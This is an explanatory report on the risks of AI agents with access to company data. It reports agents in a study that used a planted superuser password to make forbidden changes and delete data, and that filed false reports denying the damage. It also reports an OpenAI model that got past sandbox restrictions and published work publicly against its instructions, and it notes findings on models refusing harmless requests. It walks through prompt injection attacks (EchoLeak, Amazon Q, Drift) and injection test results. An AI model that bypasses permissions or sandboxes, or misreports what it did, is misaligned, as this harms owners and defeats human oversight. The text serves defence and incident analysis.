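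In other tasks the agents did find the password. It appeared in the agent's input in 106 of the 4,032 trials under least privilege, and the agent used it in 24 of those, or about one in four. Eighteen of the 24 were in a task where the user had asked for a new field in the orders table. The agent's account could not make that change, so the agent looked through the other tables, found the password and made the change as superuser. In two trials, both on other tasks, an agent used the password to delete something, causing permanent loss.

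These agents were mostly doing what the user had requested, so some owners might not call it misuse. But the company had deliberately withheld the right to change the table, and the password let the agents bypass that restriction. The token that the PocketOS agent found had the same effect. Companies can address this by keeping passwords out of anything the agent can read and disabling default administrator logins, since a guess that failed 127 times would have worked on a badly configured server.

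### Missing and false reports of damage

After an accident, the quickest way to learn what needs restoring is to ask the agent. Asking would have failed in at least 20% of the 739 trials that caused damage. In 123 of those trials, the agent submitted no report, nearly always because it ran out of turns. The 15-turn limit probably inflates this number, although real agents also stop partway when a session crashes or someone interrupts them.

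Agents wrote 616 reports after causing damage, and in at least 26 they missed or denied it. Many of these errors came from the confusion on Valkey. After emptying production by mistake, one agent reported that "Production database (database 0) was not affected". It had apparently mistaken database 0 for staging's database 1 when it ran the command, and it repeated the error in its report. An engineer who trusted the report would have had no reason to check production.

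The true number of false reports may be higher, because the researchers read only the reports their software had flagged. They advise comparing the database's contents before and after the incident instead of relying on the agent's account.

### How far to trust the study

Kaya and colleagues published seven hypotheses before the main runs, and four failed to meet the criteria the researchers had set. The three that succeeded are modest. The least-privilege hypothesis held for one kind of mistake, changes to a table's structure, which the restricted account could not make by definition. The backup result confirmed that documented procedures work, and the result on engines and models depended on the flawed measure of attempts. Much of the most useful evidence, including the separate count of original rows and most of the findings on the planted password, comes from analyses the researchers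 added after seeing the first results.

The number of trials also overstates the evidence. Repeating a task with the same model and wording gave the same result in 94% to 96% of cases, and the three wordings made little difference, so each engine has only about a dozen independent tests. With so few, even the drop on Valkey from 48 losses of original rows to none is not statistically significant when the analysis compares whole tasks. The drop still has a clear explanation, because the restricted account did not have permission to empty the database.

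The researchers build LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool, and also sell a commercial product. They disclosed that one of their tools relies on the engine's own read-only mode, so a result clearly favouring permissions over denylists would have suited them, but the scripted tests did not produce one. The researchers have published their data and code, but they don't report their planned human check of the scoring.

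The main limitation is that all six models were small, and the researchers used them to generate realistic mistakes, not to measure how often a commercial agent errs. A company can therefore learn little about its own risk from the share of trials with losses. The findings on recovery mechanisms apply more broadly, since a database engine restores a dropped table the same way whichever model dropped it.

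### Frontier models on database repairs

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on the work of a database administrator. Each of its 106 scenarios is a running PostgreSQL database with a fault, active users and large amounts of monitoring data. The agent has to find the cause and repair it without breaking safety constraints. The researchers restored the database from a snapshot before every run, so damage from one run could not affect the next.

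Eight automated systems, two of them specialised database agents running on GPT-5.5, each attempted every scenario once. They fixed the fault in 19.6% of the 848 runs, and 12.4% of the runs were safe passes. If every safe pass is also a successful repair, as the names of the measures suggest, more than a third of the successful repairs broke a safety constraint.

The best automated system passed 17.9% of scenarios safely, while the reference result for human administrators was 93.4%. Together, the automated systems safely passed 19.6% of easy scenarios and 7.6% of hard ones. Newer models may do better, but *DiagDBench* (2026), a later test of diagnosis and repair on two database engines, still reports "persistent performance limitations".

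These results weaken the objection that only small models are unsafe around a database. But they don't show how often a frontier model would destroy data, because a repair can break a safety constraint without deleting anything. Chen and colleagues also used a single engine and did not compare recovery settings, so their work does not test the findings on Cassandra's snapshots or the vendors' backups.

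### Rules for recovery

The first requirement is a copy that the agent's credential cannot delete. A backup table in the same database doesn't meet this requirement, nor does a snapshot in a cloud account where the agent has administrator rights. The copy should belong to a separate account whose password is not in any file or table the agent can read. A replica (a second server that continuously copies the first) is no substitute, because it normally repeats a deletion within seconds. If a copy has to stay in the same database or account, least privilege (giving the agent only the permissions its task needs) adds some protection.

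Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a dropped table or disk. If nobody watches the system on Sundays, the delay should be longer than a weekend, so even Railway's 48 hours is a little short. The agent should not be able to skip the delay, but in ClickHouse it can, because adding `SYNC` to the command deletes the table at once. Delayed deletion also doesn't cover deleted or overwritten rows, which accounted for most of the remaining losses of original data under least privilege.

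To recover changes made since the last good backup, a company needs a change log that reaches back at least that far. It should check whether its database engine keeps one. MySQL does by default, but MariaDB's binary log, PostgreSQL's log archive and Valkey's equivalent have to be turned on. The company also needs a copy of the log on another system, because a log stored on a deleted disk is lost with it.

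A company could also let the agent work on a branch, a separate copy of the database that people can inspect before accepting its changes. This would prevent many accidents, but the technology is immature. Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026) found in *BranchBench* that systems which create branches quickly can become 5 to 4,000 times slower to read as branches build on one another. Systems with fast reads and writes took 25 to 1,500 times longer to create or switch branches. No system they tested could handle at scale the kinds of work they expect from agents.

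Finally, somebody has to practise the restore, because an untested backup may be incomplete or take two days to load. A nightly test restore like Grigorev's covers the basic case. A fuller rehearsal would delete some rows from a test copy of the live database, use the change log to recover them to the minute, and time the process. The team should then compare the result with the original row by row and check the list of user accounts, because on MySQL and MariaDB an administrator account that the agent created could remain after the restore.

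## How outsiders turn an agent's access against its owner

Outsiders who gain control of an agent's access can cause the same losses as the agent's own mistakes. They can plant text where the agent will read it, tamper with the software it runs on, or steal credentials from an AI service and use them directly. Each route has a documented case from 2025. Researchers demonstrated the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which has no known victims. An attacker got destructive code into Amazon's Q Developer extension, but the code failed to run. Thieves stole tokens held by the Drift chatbot and used them to harm hundreds of companies.

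### How planted text becomes a command

In the deployment example, prompt injection could come through the server's log, where visitors to the shop can leave text. The harness labels the log as a tool's output, but the label is only more text, so the protection depends on the model's training to give such output less weight than the engineer's request. When that training fails, the model produces the command the visitor wanted, which is sent with the engineer's credential.

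Web developers once had a similar problem with databases, when text typed into a form could run as part of a database command. They solved it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. Developers also can't tell it to ignore every instruction it reads in a file, because agents often need to follow such instructions, for example in a project's setup guide or a ticket asking for a change.

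*Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Willison, 2025) uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. A support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and writes replies has all three. An attacker's email could lead it to look up someone else's order and send the details back. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

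An agent that reads untrusted text and has permission to delete can wipe a server, even if it has no private data and no outgoing connection. An owner who checks only for the trifecta of private data, untrusted text and an outgoing connection will overlook such an agent.

### EchoLeak, a demonstrated flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by finding relevant emails and documents and adding them to the model's input. Outsiders can add to the material Copilot searches by sending email. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how a single crafted email could extract data from the system. The attack had to get past several protections, including a Microsoft classifier that looks for injected instructions and a feature that removes links. Willison calls it an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. In that attack, the model writes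 private data into a web address, and a request for that address delivers the data to the attacker.

The attack, which news reports called "zero-click", did not require the victim to click anything in the email. However, Kumar and colleagues note that Copilot retrieved the email only during a session the user had started. The email could therefore sit harmlessly in the inbox until an employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the message.

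According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the security firm Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised its patch in May. The public learned of it on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. In a public statement reported in Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, the company said that attackers had taken no sensitive user data. Microsoft has an interest in that conclusion, but Kumar and colleagues also found no documented harm to a customer and therefore classify EchoLeak as demonstrated. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls it a "real-world" exploit, which is accurate only in that it targeted a real product.

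### The Amazon Q extension, an attack that failed

The Amazon Q Developer extension adds Amazon's coding assistant to the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025 an attacker put malicious code into an official release, version 1.84.0. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces this to a GitHub token with overly broad permissions in the system that builds the extension. The attacker used the token to commit code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included it. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* dates the commit to 13 July and reports that the extension had nearly a million installs.

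The planted code was designed to start Amazon's command-line agent on the developer's computer. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), it would have prompted the agent to wipe the machine and the developer's cloud resources. The agent could have looked for those resources itself, using whatever cloud login the developer had left open, so the attacker did not need to know what they were or steal a password for them.

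AWS found that the attacker's syntax error stopped the code from running, so the code changed no customer's systems. Because the code never ran, the incident doesn't show whether the agent would have followed the prompt. AWS revoked the token, released a clean version and told users to remove 1.84.0, because existing copies still contained the code.

The weak point was a credential at the supplier, and this code came from Amazon in an ordinary update, so a developer who inspected every file and email the agent read could still have installed it.

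### The Drift tokens, a theft with victims

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to handle sales enquiries. It held OAuth tokens, which let one service act inside another without a password. Many of these tokens gave Drift access to its customers' Salesforce accounts, which hold sales and support records.

Drift's owner, Salesloft, hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. According to The Record, Mandiant preliminarily found that an intruder had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June 2025. The intruder also got into Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens there. Google threat researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used the stolen tokens between 8 August and at least 18 August to export large volumes of Salesforce data. Larsen told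 CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline of the attack. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August, then spent several days listing the types of record and counting them. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, and deleted the export job 24 seconds after it finished. Investigators reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Salesloft cancelled the stolen tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare only heard about the problem on 23 August, six days after the theft.

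The stolen text contained more credentials, because customers had pasted passwords and tokens into support cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens there, replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. Larsen and colleagues believe that the attacker mainly wanted credentials, since the attacker searched the exported data for cloud keys and passwords. An attacker who can only read data in one system can therefore gain write access to others.

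According to these reports, the attacker used the tokens directly and did not have to manipulate the chatbot's model, so a model that resisted every injected instruction would not have prevented the theft. The scope of the tokens did limit what the attacker could reach. Google found that the attacker had also opened email in a very small number of Google accounts, but could not have reached other accounts at the same companies because those had never been connected to Drift.

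### Two more token thefts in 2026

Composio runs a service that stores tokens so that agents can use outside applications. In May 2026 an attacker took tokens for 5,001 GitHub connections and about 40 others. Composio (2026) says this was about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies that it had well over a million. One of the leaked GitHub tokens was Composio's own and gave access to its production code.

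The attacker got in through an internal agentic tool that monitored Composio's infrastructure and reported faults. From there, the attacker gained access to the automated systems that repair connectors, and eventually ran code of their choosing. Composio does not say whether this involved prompt injection. An agent built for repairs can be useful to an intruder because repair work requires permission to change systems.

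To clean up, Composio deleted every API key created before a cut-off date and warned customers that their live systems would break until they installed new keys. It could not cancel some tokens itself, and deleting a connection in its dashboard did not always cancel the token at the connected service. The damage also spread to customers of Composio's customers. Hyperagent used Composio to connect its own product to outside services, and its *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that some of its users' GitHub tokens leaked. Composio has not established everything the attacker did with the stolen tokens.

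In April 2026 the hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach that began at Context.ai, a maker of AI office software. According to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), the attacker used a token taken from Context.ai to enter a Vercel employee's Google account, and from there reached some internal systems and the credentials of a limited number of customers. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, so Context.ai would not have appeared on a list of Vercel's approved suppliers, but it should have appeared on a list of the applications that employees had connected to their work accounts.

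### What write access adds

The EchoLeak attack could only have copied data. An outsider who controls an agent with write access can also delete or alter it. The owner will probably notice a deletion but may miss an alteration. Suppose someone plants text that leads the shop's agent to change a supplier's bank details. Every system keeps working, so the shop finds out only when the supplier complains about a missing payment. By then the last correct copy of the record may have expired.

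Planted code can do further harm because it runs later, on other people's machines and with their credentials. A single commit reached everyone who installed version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q extension. The intruder at Salesloft also used write access to GitHub to add a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs that run inside a repository. Changes like these can remain after the owner replaces the stolen password, so the owner has to look for what the intruder added as well as what they took.

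Coding agents are especially exposed because they read files from strangers and can run commands. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 2025) responded to demonstrations from the website Embrace The Red of prompt injection in the company's two coding tools. If a user had a chat open and deliberately accessed a malicious file, some commands could run without human confirmation.

Asking for confirmation does not always help. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw that could let commands in a crafted project's configuration files run automatically after a developer opened the project and answered a prompt asking whether to trust it. People often have to answer such prompts before they have read the files, so a "yes" is weak evidence that the files are safe.

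### How often models follow planted instructions

Before building SABER, Hu and colleagues ran 13 models on existing safety tests, three of which measure prompt injection. InjecAgent puts malicious instructions in tool output. AgentDyn uses more open-ended tasks. Skill-Inject hides the instructions in skill files, which people add to an agent to teach it a procedure. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against five of the models.

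| Model | InjecAgent | AgentDyn | Skill-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.3% | 2.5% | 48.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.5% | 87.2% | 49.7% |

The two strongest models resisted every attack on two of the tests, but one in five attacks in skill files succeeded against GPT-5.4. This is probably because an agent is supposed to follow skill files, so a malicious line in one looks much like the legitimate lines around it. The same may apply to project files. Opus 4.6 did far worse on SABER's tasks with hidden instructions than on any of these three tests, though SABER counts harm of any kind.

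A score of zero on one test shows only that the model resisted instructions planted in the places that test covers. Kumar and colleagues found that InjecAgent's 1,054 cases cover three of the twelve attack surfaces in their registry. A model could also score zero by chance, since one that fell for 0.1% of such attacks would still resist all 1,054 about a third of the time.

These models are no longer the newest, and their successors may resist more attacks. A company that compares newer figures should check where the tester planted the instructions and whether the tester could keep revising failed attacks. NAAMSE, a test that searches for better attacks as it runs, recorded rates of 4.8% for GPT-5.4 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6.

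### Why a low rate may not be enough

Suppose an agent follows 1% of the malicious instructions it reads. The chance that it resists 100 independent attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
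| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

An attempt may take no more effort than sending an email. At Composio, the attacker tried many combinations of attacks until one worked. The company believes a language model generated them. Making the model ten times better at resisting attacks gives the owner little lasting protection if the attacker can send ten times as many messages.

Real attempts are not fully independent, however. Sending the same email 100 times to the same agent will mostly produce the same result, as Kaya and colleagues found when they repeated their database tasks, so an attacker would have to vary the wording. Dependence can also help the attacker, because a wording that works against one company will often work against others that use the same product. An attacker who can buy the product can look for that wording in private, and the victim may then see only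 one attempt.

Repeated attempts also give the owner a chance to notice the attack. A hundred strange emails in an afternoon should attract attention if someone records what the agent reads.

### Designs that limit what planted text can do

Filters and better training lower the success rate of each attempt, but attackers can compensate by trying more often. EchoLeak got past both a classifier and a link filter. An agent can instead be designed so that it cannot take a particular action once it has read untrusted text, however often an attacker tries.

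#### Separating the ingredients

The shop could split its support agent in two. One model reads each customer's email but has no tools, and returns only an order number and a category from a fixed list. Ordinary software checks that the order belongs to the sender. A second agent, which never sees the email, then looks up the order and prepares the reply. A malicious email can make the first model return the wrong category, but it cannot pass a new instruction to the second agent, which holds the credentials.

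Any detail that the fixed list doesn't cover is lost. If a customer writes that the parcel arrived but the neighbour's dog destroyed it, the email probably has to go to a person. The shop could add a free-text field to give the second agent the details, but planted instructions could then reach that agent too.

Another way to separate the ingredients is to start the agent with its full set of tools and have the harness remove those that send or change things as soon as untrusted text enters the model's input. This works for an agent that mostly handles internal files, but it would not work for the deployment agent, which has to read the log before it can repair anything. The other option is to block data from leaving by limiting which outside addresses the agent can reach, but this does not stop the agent from deleting data.

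#### Fixing the plan first

An agent can also write its plan before it reads anything from outside. Suppose an employee asks it to copy delivery dates from suppliers' emails into the stock table. The model lists the steps from that request alone: fetch the emails, extract a date from each and write it to the date column. The harness then blocks any other step. A malicious email therefore cannot make the agent export the customer list, though it can still supply a false date.

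False values still need their own checks. If the plan is to refund whatever amount the customer asks for, an attacker can ask for a large amount without adding a step to the plan. A refund cap enforced by ordinary software would limit the loss.

This design suits repetitive office work better than troubleshooting. An engineer who asks an agent to fix a failing deployment cannot know the right steps in advance, because they depend on what the log contains. A plan loose enough to allow any repair would also allow the damage an attacker wants to cause. The agent could instead investigate with read-only access and propose a repair for a person or a separate agent to carry out. This would delay every repair, even when there is no attack.

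#### Weighing the cost

More cautious models can also be less useful. Hu and colleagues ran XSTest, which checks whether models answer harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The two models that best resisted injection, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered the fewest, at 32.2% and 53.6%. The other 11 models answered between 57% and 68%. Hu and colleagues suggest that part of the two models' apparent safety comes from refusing too much. A comparison of 13 models can't establish that resistance to injection causes the refusals, and XSTest's requests are unusual, so an ordinary user would see far fewer refusals.

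How much a restriction reduces the work an agent can complete depends heavily on the type of task. A company can measure the loss by running a few hundred past tasks in a test copy of its systems, with and without the restriction, and comparing how many the agent completes. The loss may be small for order enquiries and large for debugging, in which case the company can restrict the order-enquiry agent tightly and give the debugging agent less access to production instead.

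None of these designs would have protected Drift's customers, since the thief's requests went straight to Salesforce. When an outside service holds the tokens, the owner has to limit what each token can open and be able to cancel it quickly. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its connected services every week. That shortens the useful life of a stolen token, but the thief exported Cloudflare's support cases in only three minutes.

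## How trade secrets and confidential data leak through agents

Thieves used stolen tokens to copy Cloudflare's support cases, but confidential data can also leave a company through an agent that nobody has attacked. An agent has to read a file to work on it, and the text can then end up wherever the agent sends its requests and answers.

Suppose the online shop keeps a spreadsheet with its suppliers' charges and the formula that turns them into prices. Only three managers are allowed to open it, because a competitor who had it could undercut every product. One of the managers asks an agent why the spreadsheet has started producing negative prices. While the agent works, the contents could reach the company that runs the model, a log or outside service, a public web page, or colleagues who aren't allowed to open the file.

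### Text sent to the model provider

A file's contents leave the company as soon as an agent reads it, unless the company runs the model on its own machines. The agent's harness sends the contents to the model provider's servers as part of the model's input, and usually sends them again at every later step. The provider's terms determine how long it keeps these copies, whether its staff may read them and whether it may train models on them. Practical Law's *AI Everywhere, Secrets at Risk* lists typed inputs, uploaded files and training among the ways a company can inadvertently lose trade secret protection.

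In the best-known early case, news media reported in 2023 that Samsung employees had pasted source code into the chatbot ChatGPT, and Samsung then restricted the use of such tools. Those employees chose what to paste, but a manager who asks an agent about negative prices may not know which files it will open to find the answer.

Companies can label emails and files as confidential and set rules to keep labelled items away from an AI assistant. In early 2026 this protection failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which summarised labelled emails from users' Sent and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Microsoft identified the bug on 21 January. Fox News' *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* reports that Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February but did not disclose how many organisations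 the bug affected.

Microsoft told Fox News that the users had written these emails themselves and that nobody gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". If so, the bug leaked nothing to colleagues. Microsoft's claim that its data protection policies "remained intact" is harder to accept, because the emails reached Copilot even though customers had set a policy to prevent that.

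### Logs and outside services

An agent that repairs a spreadsheet might search the web for an error message and include part of a formula from the file in the search. It might also upload the file to an online conversion service. The harness often records each command and its output, so the formula can end up in a log that more people can read than can open the original file.

Hasan and Biswas found leaked secrets in 44 of the 547 failures they studied, or 8%. Their example is the agent that took production secrets from a local file while trying to fix an error and exposed them in an outside service's logs. The category also includes passwords, text that a model memorised in training and data that crossed from one session to another, so 44 is not a count of lost trade secrets. The figure probably also misses many leaks, because a user soon notices a deleted folder but sees no sign that data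 was copied into someone else's log.

### Publication in a public place

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that published a result it should have kept inside the company. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and had found a better training method. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub as a pull request (a proposed code change). After spending an hour finding a way past the sandbox restrictions that should have blocked outside access, the model followed the contest's instructions and opened a public pull request.

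OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it. One came from a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had read the pull request during another company's evaluation and built on its method.

OpenAI does not call the method a trade secret and later described it publicly, so the leak may have done it little harm. The shop's formula could leak in the same way if an agent used it while contributing to a public project. This could happen without an attacker, because an ordinary contributor's guide can include an instruction to publish work. Kumar and colleagues also list "uncommanded publication" among the documented mechanisms of accidental failure in their registry.

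### Answers to colleagues without permission

Many companies want one assistant that can answer questions from all their documents. The simplest way to build it is to give the agent its own account with permission to read everything. When a warehouse worker asks how the shop sets its prices, the agent uses that account to request the pricing spreadsheet. Because the request comes from the agent's account, the file store checks the agent's permissions rather than the worker's and returns the contents.

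In a 2026 incident at Meta, an AI agent exposed data indirectly, through wrong advice that an employee followed. The Information reported that a "rogue" agent had taken unapproved action that exposed company and user data to employees who were not authorised to see it. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) describes how this happened. An engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum, although only the engineer was supposed to see it. An employee followed the advice, and the data was exposed for almost two hours.

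Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the agent had taken no technical action beyond posting the answer, and that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access. "Rogue" therefore describes the unapproved post better than the exposure, which happened when a person acted on the agent's advice. Limiting what the agent could read would not have prevented the exposure, but having a second engineer check the advice might have. Kumar and colleagues put events in which a person acts on an AI system's output in a separate category, where 31 of the 36 records involved real harm.

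It is hard to find a public case in which an agent simply showed employees a file they could not open themselves. An employee who sees the file may not realise that anything is wrong, and a company that finds the fault can correct it without telling anyone.

### Why no backup restores secrecy

A leak is harder to reverse than a deletion, because the owner can restore deleted data from one good copy but usually cannot find every leaked copy. A competitor's staff will remember that the shop pays a certain supplier 20% less than they do, even if they delete the shop's spreadsheet. Copies can also remain available after the owner restricts the original. In one record in Kumar and colleagues' registry, Microsoft's Copilot returned the contents of private code repositories from a cache.

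Passwords and tokens are an exception, because the owner can make a leaked one useless by replacing it. In another recorded case, researchers confirmed that 11,908 exposed credentials still worked, and the affected vendors then replaced or cancelled keys. The shop can adopt a new pricing formula, but its competitors will still know what the suppliers charge.

Speed still matters, because it limits how many people see the information. It also matters under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, which can apply to someone who obtained a secret by accident or mistake, provided that they knew or had reason to know that it was a secret and had reached them that way before they materially changed their position. If an agent emails the formula to the wrong supplier, the shop should tell the supplier at once that the file is secret and arrived by mistake. A supplier that built a product on the formula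 before being told is in a stronger position to keep using it.

### The legal tests in the United States and the European Union

The Defend Trade Secrets Act and EU Directive 2016/943, which member states have written into their national laws, protect information only if it is secret and valuable and its owner has made an effort to keep it secret. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* summarises the US definition in section 1839(3) of title 18 of the US Code. The EU definition is in Article 2 of the directive.

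| Condition | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Others who could profit from the information do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means | People who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it |
| Value | It has independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret | It has commercial value because it is secret |
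| Effort | The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret | The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret |

When an agent leaks a trade secret, the owner can fail the secrecy condition or the effort condition. If the agent publishes the formula and competitors read it, the formula is no longer secret, however careful the shop had been. If the agent sends the formula only to the model provider, competitors still do not know it, and a court would then ask whether the shop had taken reasonable measures to protect the formula when it let the agent send the file.

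#### What courts have decided about AI tools

In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, claimed that OpenAI had taken frameworks for AI development that she had created in conversations with ChatGPT. A federal court in California permanently dismissed her trade secret claim in January 2026 because she had not alleged any reasonable measures to keep the frameworks secret, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic business association. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) calls the ruling the first to directly address the effect of sharing a trade secret with a generative AI platform.

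Legal Era's *Steering Emerging Growth in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* explains that the court relied on a principle from the Supreme Court case *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. People lose their rights in a trade secret when they disclose it to others who have no obligation to keep it confidential. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke concludes from the ruling that using an AI tool to create something valuable can undermine its protection. That is too broad for a company whose provider has promised confidentiality in a contract, because the provider is then obliged to protect the information. Companies routinely share secrets with suppliers on those terms. *Trinidad* did not involve such a contract, so it leaves the point open.

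Lawyers also cite *Heppner*, a case about whether attorney-client privilege covers what a person typed into an AI tool. The court noted that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to share users' personal data with certain third parties, and concluded that users lack "substantial privacy interests" in what they tell public AI platforms. An article in the National Law Review argues that a company that enters secrets into such a tool risks a similar finding in a trade secret case. That risk is real for free consumer accounts. But *Heppner* applied a different legal test from the one used in trade secret cases, and its reasoning depends on one provider's terms, so it is a weak guide to how a court would treat a business contract with stricter terms.

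#### Whether broad agent access weakens a claim

No court appears to have decided whether a company fails to take reasonable measures to protect its trade secrets when it gives an internal agent too much access to them. Lawyers have focused on other questions. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026) identifies two core ones: whether a secret loses protection when a user submits it to an AI tool, and whether prompts and outputs can themselves be trade secrets. Neither covers an agent that finds a secret without a user submitting it.

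A competitor accused of using the shop's formula could argue that the shop had not properly protected it, because the shop limited the spreadsheet to three managers but then let an assistant used by 500 employees read it. The competitor would not need to show that the assistant caused the leak, because the effort condition concerns how the owner protected the secret. The argument would be stronger if the shop had known about the gap and could have closed it cheaply.

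The shop could reply that all 500 employees had signed confidentiality agreements. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes a ruling by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that supports this reply. A software company alleged that it required employees to sign such agreements, and its opponents argued that these were not enough. The court allowed the claim to continue, and held that whether measures to protect a secret are reasonable depends on the nature of the secret and its context. But the ruling did not concern AI, and it came at an early stage, when the company only had to allege reasonable measures. A court might also expect more protection for a formula central to the business than for a routine document.

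The expected standard may rise as well. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, describe a possible arms race in which owners must keep improving their protection as more information becomes easy to discover, and warn that some would spend too much. The law requires reasonable measures, so one mistaken answer from an agent should not by itself end protection for a secret that remains unknown outside the company. Broad access seems most damaging when it contradicts the company's own rules. If the shop has labelled the file "highly confidential", it will struggle to explain why the assistant could read it for anyone who asked.

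### Measures that protect confidential data

#### Classifying data before connecting the agent

The shop should decide which files the agent may read before connecting it to them. A label can record that decision but may not enforce it. Data loss prevention (DLP) software checks content against a company's rules and blocks whatever breaks them, but a file can be labelled "Highly Confidential" without any DLP rule for Copilot covering that label. In *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, Bertram (2026) advises administrators to check which usage rights a label grants and whether a DLP rule applies to Copilot.

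According to Bertram, information can still leak through citations, file titles and files that users upload into a prompt, even when a rule works. A title such as "Plan to close the Leeds warehouse" reveals the secret even if the assistant never opens the file. Unlabelled files are another gap. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a control for such files in its Cowork assistant, with release estimated for January 2027. The control would cover only files that Microsoft's software had already classified as sensitive.

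Bertram recommends asking the assistant the same question before and after switching the rule on. The shop could put a distinctive, harmless phrase in a labelled test file and ask the assistant for it. Repeating this test daily might also have exposed the Copilot bug, if some test items had been emails in the Sent and Drafts folders.

#### Limiting retrieval to the user's own rights

An assistant should search with the access rights of the person who asks. If a warehouse worker asks it for a spreadsheet they can't open directly, the file store then refuses the request. Many assistants search an index, a prepared copy of the documents' text, so the index has to apply the same rights and be updated quickly when they change. If a shop removes a manager's access to a secret formula on Monday but doesn't update the index until Friday, the assistant can reveal the formula to that manager for four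 more days.

In group conversations, the assistant should follow a stricter rule and use only files that every member may open, or else reply in private to the person who asked. If a manager asks about prices in a chat channel with 40 members, the manager's rights allow the assistant to read the price spreadsheet, but all 40 members would see an answer posted in the channel.

This measure cannot correct access rights that are already too broad. If someone shared the spreadsheet with the whole company by mistake, it may have gone unnoticed for years, but an assistant can find it in seconds. The shop should look for such files before it switches the assistant on.

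#### Checking the provider's terms

*Trinidad* was decided partly on the lack of any obligation to protect the information, so the most important term is a duty of confidentiality that covers everything the agent sends. The company should check the terms on training and retention separately, because a provider that promises not to train on customers' data may still store it for weeks, during which an intruder could steal it or a court could order its disclosure. The terms for a company's business account may not cover employees who use personal accounts.

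Each outside tool an agent uses has its own terms. A company's strict contract with its model provider does not bind an online service that the agent uses to convert a spreadsheet. Running an open-weight model on the company's own servers keeps data from the model provider, but the agent can still send data out through its tools.

#### Scanning what leaves

A scanner can inspect text before it reaches the model or leaves the company. According to a notice from Microsoft, its data loss prevention rules for Copilot can block prompts that contain sensitive information and keep such prompts from triggering an external web search. They can also exclude labelled files and emails, as well as emails from outside the organisation.

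Scanners are best at recognising information with a fixed format, such as card numbers and access tokens, but trade secrets seldom have one. If the agent describes the shop's pricing formula as "cost plus a third, less 5% for slow sellers", a scanner that looks for the spreadsheet's text will probably miss it. A scanner that blocks every mention of costs and discounts would interrupt much of the shop's ordinary work.

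To protect its most valuable secrets, the shop can let the agent contact only outside addresses on an approved list. This works however the agent phrases the text, but a fault in the sandbox can defeat it, as OpenAI found. The shop can also give the agent less confidential data. The agent needs the formula to find out why prices have turned negative, but it doesn't need the real charges, so the manager can replace the charges with invented figures that produce the same error.

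## Limiting what an agent's credentials allow

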